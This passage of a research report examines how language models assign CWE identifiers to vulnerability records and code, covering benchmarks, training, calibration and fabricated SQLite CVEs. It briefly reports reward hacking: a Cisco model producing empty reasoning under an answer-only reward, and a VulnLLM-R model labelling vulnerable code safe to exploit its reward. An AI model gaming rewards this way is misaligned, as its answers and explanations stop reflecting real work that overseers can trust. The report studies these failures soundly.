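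Jafarikhah and colleagues studied a related task, rating severity rather than assigning CWE identifiers. They gave six general models more than 31,000 CVE descriptions and asked for ratings on the standard CVSS metrics, such as whether an attacker needs an account. GPT-5 was the best overall. On the account metric, it was right in 71.6 per cent of cases, compared with 49.5 per cent for always giving the most common answer. The models tended to fail on the same records, and combining their answers helped only marginally. The researchers attributed this partly to descriptions that were ambiguous or lacked necessary context. The same descriptions can't be much more informative about root causes, which CNAs often don't mention. But faulty reference ratings would also produce shared errors, and the researchers treated the published ratings as correct.

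The level of detail is the best supported of the three explanations, and it probably accounts for a little under half of the misses. It is unclear how the rest divide between label errors and missing information, because the description alone often isn't enough to tell them apart. If a record labelled CWE-125 describes only an information leak, the label may be wrong, or the CNA may have known something it didn't write down. To separate the two, someone would have to check the records that all the strong models miss against the patches.

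### Training with the identifier as the reward

A program can check a CWE identifier instantly, which makes the task suitable for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model tries out answers and receives rewards. Cisco first fine-tuned its 8B model on about two million worked examples, over a quarter of them about security. For each prompt in the next stage, the model wrote five responses. A program gave a response 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't, and then compared each response with the rest of its group:

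```
advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

Suppose two of the five responses to a description give the reference label. The average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the two correct responses each get an advantage of 1.22 and the other three each get −0.82. Training then makes responses like the two correct ones more likely and those like the other three less likely.

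This stage raised the model's score from 69.5 to 75.3 per cent on CTIBench and from 64.4 to 70.4 per cent on the newer records. Yang and colleagues credit better reasoning, but learning how people label records would also raise the scores, because the model is rewarded for matching the labels, including their quirks. If a description mentions the multiplication in the C example but the record is labelled CWE-122, a response that correctly argues for CWE-190 earns no reward. The model also improved by 12.7 points on a general test of following instructions, so some of the gain may come from following the prompt more closely.

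The method stalls when every response is wrong, which happens often with rare weaknesses. All five responses then have the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that description. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026), whose list had 944 CWE identifiers, handles this by giving the reference label to a slowly updated copy of the model when none of eight responses is fully correct. The copy writes a short rationale for the label, and a filter removes rationales that are poor or that reveal the hint. The model then trains on the rest as though they were responses to the original prompt, which doesn't include the label. Over twelve security tests, this scored 4.3 points higher on average than reinforcement learning alone, though only some of those tests involve CWE identifiers.

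### What a model's explanation is evidence of

In Cisco's first attempt at reinforcement learning, the model gave correct final answers with empty or meaningless reasoning. For example, it might write only "No" as its reasoning, whatever the prompt. The reward depended only on the final answer, and the training formula happened to favour short responses, so training did not encourage useful reasoning. Cisco then added a format penalty for reasoning that was missing, very short or repetitive, and the model resumed writing passages that look like analysis.

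The episode shows that a model can reach the right identifier without writing out its reasoning. The penalty didn't change this, because it checks the form of the reasoning, not whether the reasoning is true or whether the answer depends on it. Yang and colleagues present the visible reasoning as something security staff can audit. Staff can check it for mistakes, but finding none wouldn't show that the model chose the identifier for those reasons. Cisco doesn't report how accurate the model was in the first attempt, so it's unclear whether the restored reasoning improved the answers.

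Other training methods raise the same doubt. In Minerva, some of the training rationales were written to justify a label already given. Primus used OpenAI's o1-preview to write solutions to CTIBench questions and kept only those with the correct final answer. This filter keeps bad arguments that reach the right answer and discards good ones when the reference label is wrong.

An explanation can still be useful as a set of claims to check. If a model outputs CWE-122 and cites the phrase "heap-based buffer overflow", anyone can confirm that the phrase is in the record and fits the entry. For the same record, a model might instead output CWE-190 with the explanation that a multiplication wrapped around before the program allocated memory. This is true of the image viewer, but the record doesn't mention a multiplication. The explanation is a good guess based on how such bugs usually arise, and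 it would be just as plausible for a heap overflow with a different cause.

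## Naming the weakness from source code

The image viewer's source code includes the multiplication that wraps around, which the CVE record left out. Phrases like "heap-based buffer overflow" make it possible to classify CVE descriptions even by counting words, but the code contains no such phrase and nothing in it marks the faulty line, so a model has to find the bug before it can name the weakness.

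The cause may also lie outside the code the model gets. If the programmer had split the C example into three functions and the model got only the one with the loop, it could answer CWE-122 at best. *SecVulEval* (Ahmed, Harzevili and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that most vulnerabilities in C and C++ code cannot be identified correctly without some outside context, such as other functions, type definitions or global variables.

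### Detection times naming

A report on a vulnerable piece of code is fully correct if the model detects the bug and gives it the right identifier:

```
P(correct report) = P(detection) × P(correct name, given detection)
```

Suppose two tools examine the same 100 vulnerable functions:

| | Detected | Named correctly | Calculation | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 80 | 48 | 0.80 × 0.60 | 48% |
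| Tool B | 50 | 48 | 0.50 × 0.96 | 48% |

Tools A and B have the same overall score, but A is poor at naming weaknesses and B misses half the bugs. Neither factor covers false alarms on safe code, which need a separate count.

"Detected" can be misleading, because many tests count a detection whenever the model flags a vulnerable function for any reason. A model might flag the C example by wrongly reporting that the program uses `table` after freeing it. The test would record a detection and a naming error, although the model never found the bug.

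### Identifiers built into static analysis rules

A static analysis tool uses rules to search code for known patterns without running it, so it doesn't report bugs that match no rule. Each rule's author chooses one or more CWE identifiers in advance, and the tool attaches them to every match. When a rule finds the kind of bug it was written for, those identifiers are as accurate as the author's choice.

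Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025), in *LLM-CSEC*, had ten language models write C and C++ programs from 84 prompts, then scanned the programs with GitHub's CodeQL, Snyk Code and Meta's CodeShield. These are some of CodeQL's counts for programs that the models wrote without special security instructions:

| Identifier | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-252, unchecked return value | 44 | 30 | 38 | 22 |
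| CWE-253, incorrect check of return value | 44 | 29 | 38 | 22 |
| CWE-120, buffer copy without checking size | 9 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | 8 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| CWE-805, buffer access with incorrect length | 8 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

Failing to check a value and checking it incorrectly are different mistakes, so four models are unlikely to have made both equally often. One CodeQL rule probably carries both identifiers, so each match adds to both counts. The three buffer entries probably share a rule too. Shahid and colleagues don't discuss this, and they compare models partly by how many different identifiers CodeQL found. Shared rules would make that number overstate the variety of bugs.

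An identifier chosen in advance can also be wrong for a particular bug. CodeQL's counts for CWE-190 are almost the same as those for CWE-789 (excessive memory allocation), so these two probably share a rule as well. If that rule matched the C example, it would correctly report CWE-190 but also wrongly report CWE-789, because the program requests only 16 bytes.

The three tools also seem to report weaknesses at different levels of abstraction. On the same programs, Snyk Code's most frequent identifier was CWE-122 (heap overflow) and CodeShield's was CWE-119, the general entry for memory buffers. CodeQL reported CWE-787 more than a hundred times and CWE-122 only twice. Shahid and colleagues did not match individual findings, so some of these differences may come from the tools finding different bugs. No identifier appeared in all three tools' results, and Shahid and colleagues count only three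 that CodeQL and Snyk Code shared. There is a fourth, relative path traversal, but the CodeQL results list it as CWE-023 and the Snyk results as CWE-23, so a program comparing the identifiers as text would miss the match.

### Three models and eight weaknesses

In *Can Open Large Language Models Catch Vulnerabilities?*, Lopes, Gasiba and colleagues (2025) measured detection and naming separately. They used Big-Vul, a collection of C and C++ functions from open-source projects with vulnerabilities disclosed between 2010 and 2019. In early trials, models gave inconsistent identifiers for the same code, so the researchers kept only the eight weaknesses with at least 100 different vulnerable examples. They randomly chose 100 examples of each and added 100 functions with no known vulnerability.

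The models were Llama 3 (a general-purpose model from Meta with 70 billion parameters), Codestral (a programming model from Mistral) and DeepSeek R1 (a reasoning model). The prompt contained the eight identifiers and instructions to choose the best match, even an approximate one, or state that the code had no vulnerability, without explaining the answer.

| Model | Vulnerable code flagged | Safe code flagged | Correct identifier |
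|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 97.4% | 75% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.9% | 72% | 16.2% |
| Codestral | 83.2% | 58% | 16.9% |

It isn't entirely clear whether the last column is a share of all 800 vulnerable functions or only of those the model flagged. If it covers all 800, Codestral named the weakness correctly in 20 per cent of the vulnerable functions it flagged (16.9 divided by 83.2). If it covers only the flagged ones, that rate is 16.9 per cent, and Codestral both flagged and correctly named 14 per cent of all the vulnerable functions. Both rates are poor, since giving the same identifier every time would be right for 12.5 per cent.

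Lopes and colleagues conclude that the models can often tell that something is wrong with the code but not what it is. The false alarms make the models' ability to detect vulnerable code less certain, since flagging every function would give a perfect detection rate. The models flagged vulnerable code only 13 to 25 percentage points more often than safe code, so some of their detections probably came from a general tendency to flag C code.

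False alarms matter even more when most code is safe. In all of Big-Vul, 4.5 per cent of functions are vulnerable, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025). If Llama 3 performed the same way on 1,000 functions, 50 of them vulnerable, it would flag 49 of the vulnerable ones and about 712 of the safe ones. It would name 8 bugs correctly, or about one for every 95 functions it flagged.

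Llama 3 strongly favoured CWE-20 (improper input validation) and CWE-119 whatever the reference label. Those two come first in the published list. Lopes and colleagues suspect that their position influenced the model, and plan to test this by changing the order. Codestral and DeepSeek R1 made similar mistakes, though Codestral was comparatively good at recognising CWE-200 (exposure of sensitive information). None of the three models gave an identifier outside the list, and none answered CWE-787, even for the 100 functions with that label.

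The list of eight options made some of these errors likely. CWE-119 is the parent of both CWE-787 and CWE-125, so a model that chose CWE-119 for an out-of-bounds write labelled CWE-787 was right about the code but got no credit. A model could not tell from the code which of the two labels the labeller had used. MITRE discourages using three of the eight options, CWE-20, CWE-119 and CWE-200.

### Small programs with open answers

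DeepSeek R1 did far better on *CASTLE* (Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, 2025), for which security experts wrote 250 short C programs covering 25 weaknesses. Six of the ten programs for each weakness contain exactly one vulnerability, and the other four contain none. The prompt did not list the possible weaknesses. Models had to give the line, the CWE number and a short explanation for each bug they reported, and could report several bugs per program.

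| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-o3-mini | 63% | 78% |
| CodeQL | 48% | 29% |

The published scoring formula counts a vulnerability as found only if the tool's answers include the right weakness, so recall here combines detection and naming. Because DeepSeek R1's combined rate is 90 per cent, neither factor can be much lower than that. (The figures are approximate because correct findings and misses add up to more than the 150 vulnerable programs, which suggests that some programs count more than once.)

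The same model scored 16 per cent on Big-Vul, so the difference comes mostly from the tests. The CASTLE programs average 42 lines and are complete, so the cause is always visible. Experts also revised ambiguous programs until one weakness clearly fitted best, or chose a more general label. Big-Vul consists of functions taken out of large projects, with labels originally chosen for CVE records.

Allowing several answers helped too. A model that is unsure between two names for the same bug can give both, which is easier than choosing one. Models were told in the prompt that they would gain five points for each bug found and lose one for each false alarm, so reporting any finding with more than a one-in-six chance of being right would raise their expected score. This scoring may explain some of DeepSeek R1's 166 false findings.

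Even when a model can answer with any CWE, it may choose one that is more or less specific than the reference label. In one CASTLE program, `scanf` reads a username of any length into a 12-byte array on the stack. The reference label is CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write), which is worth ten points, including a bonus for common weaknesses. By the published formula, a model that answered only CWE-121 (stack-based buffer overflow) would lose a point, although CWE-121 describes the same bug more specifically.

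The good results may not carry over to longer code. In a preliminary trial, Dubniczky and colleagues merged several safe programs into a single program of more than 400 lines, and the models tended to report bugs that weren't there. When the researchers hid one real bug in it, most models failed to find it reliably.

### Checking the reason for a flag

*SecVulEval* tests whether a model has found the actual bug, though it doesn't score CWE identifiers. Ahmed and colleagues built a set of 25,440 C and C++ functions and tested five models on 300 of them. Each model first listed possible problems, then requested definitions from elsewhere in the project, looked for a vulnerability, and checked its own result. The researchers read the answers and counted a bug as found only if the model pointed to a relevant statement and explained the problem correctly.

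| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Bug located and explained | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.6% | 53.2% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.1% | 49.2% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 34.9% | 15.5% | 44% |
| Codestral-22B | 45.8% | 18.8% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 46.3% | 9.7% | 21% |

The last column is a rough estimate of how often a model that flagged a vulnerable function had found the bug. For DeepSeek-Coder, it was about one time in five. Low naming rates in other tests may therefore be partly due to models not finding the bug.

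Even this stricter test doesn't require a model to identify the root cause. Ahmed and colleagues accepted an answer that pointed only to the statement where the damage occurs, if the explanation was correct. In the C example, a model could pass by pointing to `memcpy` without mentioning the multiplication. That answer would support CWE-122 but not CWE-190.

The models also reported some weaknesses far too often, especially null pointer use (CWE-476), use of freed memory (CWE-416) and integer overflow (CWE-190). GPT-4.1, for instance, reported a possible null pointer that the function had checked a few lines earlier. So when a model labels code CWE-190, someone still has to confirm that the number can overflow.

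### Training a model to name what it finds

In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to detect vulnerabilities and label them with their CWE identifiers. They counted an answer as correct only if the identifier was right, and they report that the model outperformed larger commercial models.

One model builds its own short list by examining the code four times and collecting between two and five candidate weaknesses. It then examines the code again and chooses among them. Choosing from a list is easier than answering an open question, and nobody has to supply the list in advance. But if none of the first four attempts produces CWE-190, the model cannot choose it.

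Nie and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, giving the highest reward for detecting a vulnerability and naming it correctly, and a smaller one for detection alone. The model got worse, increasingly labeling vulnerable code as safe. They suspect that it was exploiting the reward, because labeling code as safe is much easier than finding a bug and naming it.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a fully correct answer earns 1, a correct detection with the wrong name earns 0.5, and anything else earns 0. A model that thinks a function has a 50 per cent chance of being vulnerable, and can name one bug in five, compares two expected rewards:

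```
"vulnerable":  0.5 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.3
"safe":        0.5 × 1                     = 0.5
```

The model should call the code safe unless it is more than 62.5 per cent sure that the code is vulnerable. If only detection were rewarded, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Rewarding names can therefore make a model miss more bugs, unless the reward makes up for the extra difficulty of naming.

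### From one function to a whole repository

A repository contains all of a project's code, which usually includes the cause of a bug but also thousands of unrelated functions. Nie and colleagues turned their model into an agent, a program in which a model can use tools and decide what to look at next. The agent examines every function in turn. For each one, the model starts with the functions along three randomly chosen routes by which the program can reach it, and can then request others by name. If the C example were split across three functions, the agent could fetch the one with the multiplication.

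The agent found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in five widely used projects. This is good evidence that it can detect vulnerabilities, but not that it names them correctly, because a new vulnerability has no reference label until someone maps it to a CWE entry.

Their project-level test data also don't require the model to search through a repository. For the part taken from a data set called ARVO, the prompt includes the functions that the program was running when it crashed and marks those that the developers later changed. The model gets context from several files but doesn't have to find the relevant code itself. The project-level data cover only three weaknesses, compared with 45 in the function-level test for C and C++.

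*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) reverses the task. An agent gets a description of a weakness and must find the files in a repository that contain it, with no other hints about the location. This tests whether the agent can recognise a given weakness in unfamiliar code, which is a separate skill from choosing the right name from hundreds.

The detection and naming experiments above used language models from 2025 or earlier, which have since been superseded. The models' scores are more useful for showing how test design affects results than for judging the agents of late 2026.

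### How code inherits a CWE identifier

Most data sets of real vulnerable code take their CWE identifiers from CVE records. Researchers start with a record that links to a fixing commit, the code changes that repaired the vulnerability. They extract every function the commit changed, label the old versions vulnerable and the new versions safe, and give the old versions the record's CWE identifier. If that identifier is wrong or disputed, the code's label is too.

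A fixing commit often contains other changes. Suppose the image viewer's developers fix the bug by calculating `size` in 64 bits and, in the same commit, rename a variable that three other functions use. If the CVE record lists CWE-122, all four functions enter the data set labeled as heap overflows, though three have no bug. A model that correctly labeled those three safe and the fourth CWE-190 would score zero out of four.

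Several data sets try to filter out such cases. One version of PrimeVul, a widely used collection of C and C++ functions, keeps a function only if the commit changed no others. Kaniewski and colleagues describe a second version that checks the changed functions against the CVE description. Ahmed and colleagues keep a function if it is the only one changed in its file, or if the CVE record or commit message mentions it. Their rule would still accept all three innocent functions if each were in a different file. PrimeVul's first rule would reject them, but it also discards bugs whose repair involves several functions, in which cause and effect are probably furthest apart.

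Filtered data sets still have problems. Nie and colleagues trained models directly on PrimeVul and got poor results, which they blamed on wrong labels and missing context. They also found that some patches don't fully repair the code, so some of the "safe" versions in such data sets are still vulnerable.

The fixing commit shows where developers repaired the bug, which may not be where it began. *VICBench* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) traced 100 vulnerabilities, covering 48 weaknesses, back to the commits that introduced them. In one case, a Java login library began accepting unsigned identity tokens in 2016. Developers moved the code to another file in 2018 and fixed it in 2021, and two automatic tracing methods wrongly identified the move as the origin of the bug. The better of the two methods had an F1 of only 40.1 per cent across the whole set, which shows how hard it is to recover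 a bug's history automatically. *VICBench* doesn't test naming. Some repairs only add code, such as a missing permission check, so there is no faulty line to trace.

Nie and colleagues labeled the ARVO examples without using CVE records. They ran an input that crashes the program and derived the identifier from the error message of a memory checker like AddressSanitizer. This avoids disagreements between CNAs and the NVD, but such tools report only the memory error, so a model that answered CWE-190 for the C example would get no credit.

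Older CVE labels have other problems. Kaniewski and colleagues reviewed 227 studies of vulnerability detection with language models and examined the labels in twelve data sets. They found many uses of entries that MITRE discourages, including CWE-20, CWE-119 and CWE-200, as well as the grouping CWE-399.

The examples are also very unevenly distributed. In the data sets of real code, the 25 most common weaknesses typically account for about 80 per cent of the labels, and many others have only one or two examples. Another 555 weaknesses to which MITRE allows mapping have no vulnerable example in any of the twelve data sets. Collecting more functions would help with some of these but not all, because some weaknesses arise only when two components that each work correctly are combined, and a single function rarely shows that.

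## Checking and using a model's classifications

An organisation that uses a model to classify a new bug has no reference label to check the answer against. It can still check the answer against the CWE list, the text or code the model received, and the model's other answers to the same question.

### Six checks

| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The number exists in the stated CWE version | A number MITRE never issued | CWE-1282 typed for CWE-1284 |
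| The entry is a weakness | CWE-399, a grouping | CWE-79 for a missing permission check |
| The mapping label allows it | CWE-20, which is discouraged | CWE-122 where the root cause is CWE-190 |
| The name matches the number | "CWE-191, integer overflow" | The right number and name of the wrong weakness |
| The cited evidence is in the input | A quotation the model made up | A real quotation that describes only an impact |
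| Repeated runs agree | A guess that changes each time | A mistake the model makes every time |

The first four checks need only a copy of the CWE list. The list's version matters because a number can be valid in one release and not in another. The program should convert spellings such as CWE-023 to CWE-23 before looking them up.

A number drawn at random from all the entries in version 5.0 would pass both of the first two checks 65 per cent of the time.

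Of the four mapping labels, only "prohibited" justifies rejecting an answer outright. If the model gives a discouraged entry, the program can prompt it for a more specific one. If the entry is labeled "allowed with review," a person should compare it with its child entries.

Checking a CWE number against its name works only if the model recalls both from memory. CWE-191 is integer underflow, so "CWE-191, integer overflow" contains a mistake. A program can't tell whether the number or the name is wrong, so it should ask the model again. If the prompt already includes the official entries, the model copies the number and name from there, and they nearly always match.

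The evidence check requires a prompt that asks for exact quotations. If a model classified the image viewer's record as CWE-190 and quoted a phrase about multiplication, it would fail the check because the record has no such phrase. If it answered CWE-94, code injection, and quoted "execute code", it would pass, although those words describe an impact. The CWE CVE Benchmark also suggests searching the description for an entry's characteristic terms. Searching only for the entries' names would reject some good answers. For example, "insecure direct object reference" shares no words with "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key", the name of the matching entry.

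Repeated runs are informative only if something varies between them. At temperature zero a model mostly repeats itself, so the tester needs a higher temperature or a harmless change to the prompt, such as reordering the permitted answers. Lopes and colleagues saw inconsistent identifiers for the same code, while the leading models' scores in Cisco's comparison barely changed between runs. But runs with the same score can still give different answers. Two runs that each score 73 per cent could both be right on as few as 46 per cent of the records.

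An answer can pass all six checks and still be wrong. CWE-122 passes them all for the image viewer's record, but the source code shows that CWE-190 is the better answer.

### What a tool should record

The CWE CVE Benchmark's guidance for builders of mapping tools covers what a reviewer would need to judge an answer. A tool must explain each identifier and cite specific evidence from the description or the references. It should also list the alternatives it rejected, with reasons, and justify the abstraction level. For the image viewer, it would be useful for the tool to list CWE-190 as rejected because the record mentions no arithmetic. An analyst with access to the code would then know to look for arithmetic there.

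A tool can follow this format and still give a poor reason. In the project's sample output, an imaginary tool picks CWE-79 for a case of stored cross-site scripting, in which a website saves the attacker's script and serves it to later visitors. The tool rejects CWE-80 because, it says, CWE-79 describes the stored nature of the bug more precisely. But CWE-79 is the parent of CWE-80 and covers every kind of cross-site scripting, stored or not.

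When a record has little information, the tool should flag it and avoid giving a weakly supported answer. When the evidence fits several entries equally well, it should document the uncertainty instead of picking one arbitrarily. The project also requires a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each identifier and for the record as a whole. Both scores must be lower when the description is vague.

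### Confidence and abstention

A confidence score should show how likely an answer is to be right. Trained classifiers produce a probability for each weakness. A language model can write a number when asked, or a program can run the model several times and use the share of answers that agree, so four matching answers out of five give 0.8. None of these numbers is automatically accurate. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of its answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

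To measure calibration, a tester sorts the answers into bands and compares the average confidence in each band with the accuracy. These numbers are invented:

| Confidence | Records | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and above | 500 | 0.95 | 460 | 92% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 144 | 72% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 180 | 0.60 | 90 | 50% |
| Below 0.5 | 120 | 0.40 | 36 | 30% |

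This model is overconfident in every band. Averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of records, gives a calibration error of 6.1 percentage points.

The scores are still useful, because accuracy rises with confidence. The organisation can set a threshold below which the program abstains and passes the record to a person. Coverage is the share of records that the program answers.

| Threshold | Coverage | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
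|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 730 | 270 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 694 | 186 | 79% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 604 | 96 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 460 | 40 | 92% |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 removes 56 wrong answers, but people then have to label 200 more records, 144 of which the model had right. The extra labeling may be worthwhile for a CNA about to publish the labels, but it is probably a waste of time if an analyst reviews every suggestion anyway.

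A confidence threshold can fail even when a model is well calibrated. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.73, and was right 73 per cent of the time, would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The benchmark project requires confidence scores but lists no calibration metric, so a leaderboard using only the listed metrics wouldn't show whether a tool's confidence matches its accuracy.

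Faulty reference labels also distort the measurement. In the earlier calculation, a model with a true accuracy of 95 per cent scored 76 per cent. If that model gave each answer a confidence of 0.95, its confidence scores would be accurate, but the test would show it as overconfident by 19 points. Lowering the confidence scores to fit the test would make them reflect the model's chance of agreeing with a labeller rather than its chance of being correct.

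A confidence threshold does not catch errors the model makes with high confidence. According to the CVE Program (2026), Erick Galinkin of Nvidia told a forum in July that models used to triage vulnerability reports can misclassify them and fail without clear warning.

Instead of abstaining, a tool can offer an analyst a short list. In research that Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented at the same forum, models were better at judging whether code was vulnerable than at identifying which weakness it had, and they could find the right family of weaknesses but choose the wrong member. The results support using models to narrow the candidates, but not as authoritative classifiers. The reference labels came from the NVD by way of SecVulEval, and Okeke acknowledged that they may contain errors, so in some of these cases the labeller rather than the model may have chosen the wrong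 member.

### How errors distort counts

Many users of CWE data never look at individual labels and only want to know how common each weakness is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 bugs are cases of server-side request forgery (CWE-918). A model finds 80 per cent of them, and it wrongly gives the same label to 3 per cent of the other bugs:

```
correctly labelled    0.80 × 50   =  40
wrongly labelled      0.03 × 950  =  28.5
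reported total                       68.5
```

The model flags about 68 cases, which is about 37 per cent too many, and about two in five of those flagged are false. A 3 per cent error rate produces this many false cases because it applies to a group 19 times as large as the one being counted.

With the same error rates, the model would undercount a common weakness. If 200 of the 1,000 bugs were CWE-918, it would report 184, made up of 160 correct classifications and 24 false positives. The errors cancel when the true share is about 13 per cent; below that the model reports too many cases, and above it too few. A ranking based on these counts would therefore understate the difference in frequency between rare and common weaknesses.

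Reported trends are also flatter than the true ones. If the true number of CWE-918 bugs doubled from 50 to 100, the reported number would rise by only 56 per cent, from 68.5 to 107. Counting only the confident answers could add another bias, because models do worst on rare weaknesses and a confidence threshold would probably remove more of those.

A count can also be right when many of the labels are wrong. If the model mislabelled 1 per cent of the other bugs instead of 3 per cent, it would report 49.5 cases, almost exactly the true number, because the 10 real cases it missed would be offset by about as many false ones. Its results would be good enough for a chart of how many cases there are, but not for a list of bugs to repair.

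### Correcting a count with a hand-checked sample

If the two error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true share:

```
true share = (reported share − false label rate) / (detection rate − false label rate)
           = (0.0685 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03)
           = 0.05
```

The rates have to come from bugs that people have checked, preferably from the same collection, because a model's rates on a published benchmark may differ from its rates on that collection. A plain random sample is inefficient because only about 10 of 200 bugs would be true cases of CWE-918, too few to estimate a detection rate. It is better to sample separately from the bugs the model labelled CWE-918 and from the rest, and to estimate the number of true cases in each group directly.

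Suppose the collection has 100,000 bugs and the error rates are the same as before. The results might look like this:

| Model's answer | Bugs | Checked by hand | True CWE-918 in sample | Estimated true CWE-918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-918 | 6,850 | 500 | 292 | 4,000 |
| Any other | 93,150 | 2,000 | 21 | 978 |

The corrected total is 4,978, with a margin of error of about 510. The true number is 5,000, and the model's raw count of 6,850 is far outside the margin. Analysts had to check only 2.5 per cent of the bugs.

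The method works less well on a small collection. With 1,000 bugs, analysts might check all 68 that the model labelled CWE-918, find 40 true cases, then check 200 of the rest and find two that it missed. The estimate would be 49, but the plausible range would run from the low forties to about seventy, so even after 268 checks they couldn't rule out the model's uncorrected count of 68. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the missed cases, because each one found in the sample represents nearly five in the collection.

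The correction also depends on the quality of the hand labels. Reviewers should label each record from the advisory and the patch, without seeing the model's answer, and they need one rule for chains. For example, if a gap in a list of forbidden addresses lets a forged request through, they must agree whether to count CWE-184 or CWE-918. They also need to label a new sample whenever the model or the mix of records changes, as the mix did after NIST's cutback in April 2026.

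Reviewers can report errors to whoever published the label. CyberSecAI's *CISA Vulnrichment*, a guide that promotes language models as an aid to analysts, describes three problem reports to CISA's enrichment project. CISA's team made the changes on the next working day, but three reports don't show how well it would handle thousands.

### A suitable label for a bug that doesn't exist

In late July 2026, dozens of CVE records appeared for flaws in SQLite, a widely used database program, and in two other products. One record, CVE-2026-51302, describes a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. CISA added the identifier CWE-416, "Use After Free", according to NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026). INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, gave the same identifier for a similar record in *CVE-2026-51303* (2026).

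Neither bug exists. For the security company JFrog, Berger (2026) compared six of the SQLite records with SQLite's source code in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*. CVE-2026-51302 lists two functions in version 3.41 as the source of the bug, but SQLite's developers didn't add one of them until 2025, and the other doesn't release any memory. Another advisory cites lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has 2,706 lines. Berger also ran the attack supplied with each advisory on a copy of SQLite built with AddressSanitizer, and none of the attacks caused a crash.

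In a wider audit of 55 advisories from the same GitHub account, JFrog found that 54 were fabricated and one contained a real bug with unverified details. Berger doesn't explain how JFrog checked the advisories outside the group of six, but other evidence supports its finding. Richard Hipp (2026), who created SQLite, wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that a random sampling had found no valid ones. Coopersmith (2026) noted on 31 July, in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, that MITRE appeared to have rejected the whole batch that day. There is less evidence about who or what wrote the advisories. Berger attributes them to a language model partly because an AI-text detector flagged them, and such detectors make mistakes.

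CWE-416 fit these descriptions, which name the weakness outright, and it would pass all six checks. The evidence check compares the answer only with the description, so it can't detect that the description was invented. An analyst working from the same text would have chosen the same entry. A reader can therefore use a plausible identifier to learn what kind of bug the record describes, but not to confirm that the bug exists.

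To find that out, someone has to compare the record with the product. At the July forum, Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described MINT, a tool under development that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist. It should catch the missing function, but it might miss the advisory that cites lines 1012 and 1026 of a real file, where Berger found a comment and an unrelated memory allocation. Catching that kind of error takes a reader who understands the code. A model may be able to do some of this work. Hipp passed on a report from the software company SUSE that it had run many of the records through Claude, which labeled them as fabricated.

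The records got this far because nobody had to reproduce the bugs. Coopersmith says that MITRE and most other CNAs that assign CVE IDs to bugs in other people's code trust whoever requests one, often because they lack the money or software to check. According to Hipp, MITRE did not try to contact SQLite's developers.

All six records that Berger examined describe use-after-free bugs (CWE-416), so anyone who downloaded the CVE list that week and counted weaknesses would have included invented cases. The CWE CVE Benchmark advises leaving rejected records out of a test set, and removing or marking any that the CVE Program rejects later.

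### How institutions are responding

The CVE Program held its forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery on 30 July, the day Berger's findings came out. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered. In a survey of attendees, many described a sharp rise in reports, with more duplicates and false findings, and several said that obviously bad reports were giving way to polished ones that are just as wrong. Some also said that AI had made it quicker to draft CVE records and add data to them. The organisers treated the survey as a trial run, and the respondents had chosen to attend, so the results don't indicate how common these complaints are. The forum reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme.

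NIST published its request for comments on the NVD on 12 August. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the request has 30 questions and that NIST wants the database to become "continuous, contextual, and automated". TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database* reports that NIST is asking which parts of vulnerability management AI can automate and which should stay under human review. NIST also asks about auditability. For CWE labels, that would presumably mean keeping the evidence and rejected alternatives that the benchmark project wants tools to record.

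NIST started work without waiting for the replies. *Shaping the NVD for the Future* announces plans to release V-etalon, an AI tool to help add data to vulnerability records, on GitHub. NIST also scheduled a webinar for 17 September on an AI agent workflow for the NVD and promised early results from its use there (NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026)). Neither announcement specifies whether the AI chooses CWE identifiers. If it does, users will need to know which labels came from a model, because testing another model against those labels would measure agreement between the two models.

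The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, and the Software Safety Institute replied jointly to NIST. In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek propose four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE ecosystem, a broader aim than automating one database. CISA has focused on the quality of the records. Its September white paper sets out four dimensions of quality for the CVE Program, according to gHale's *Change on Horizon for CVE Program* (2026).
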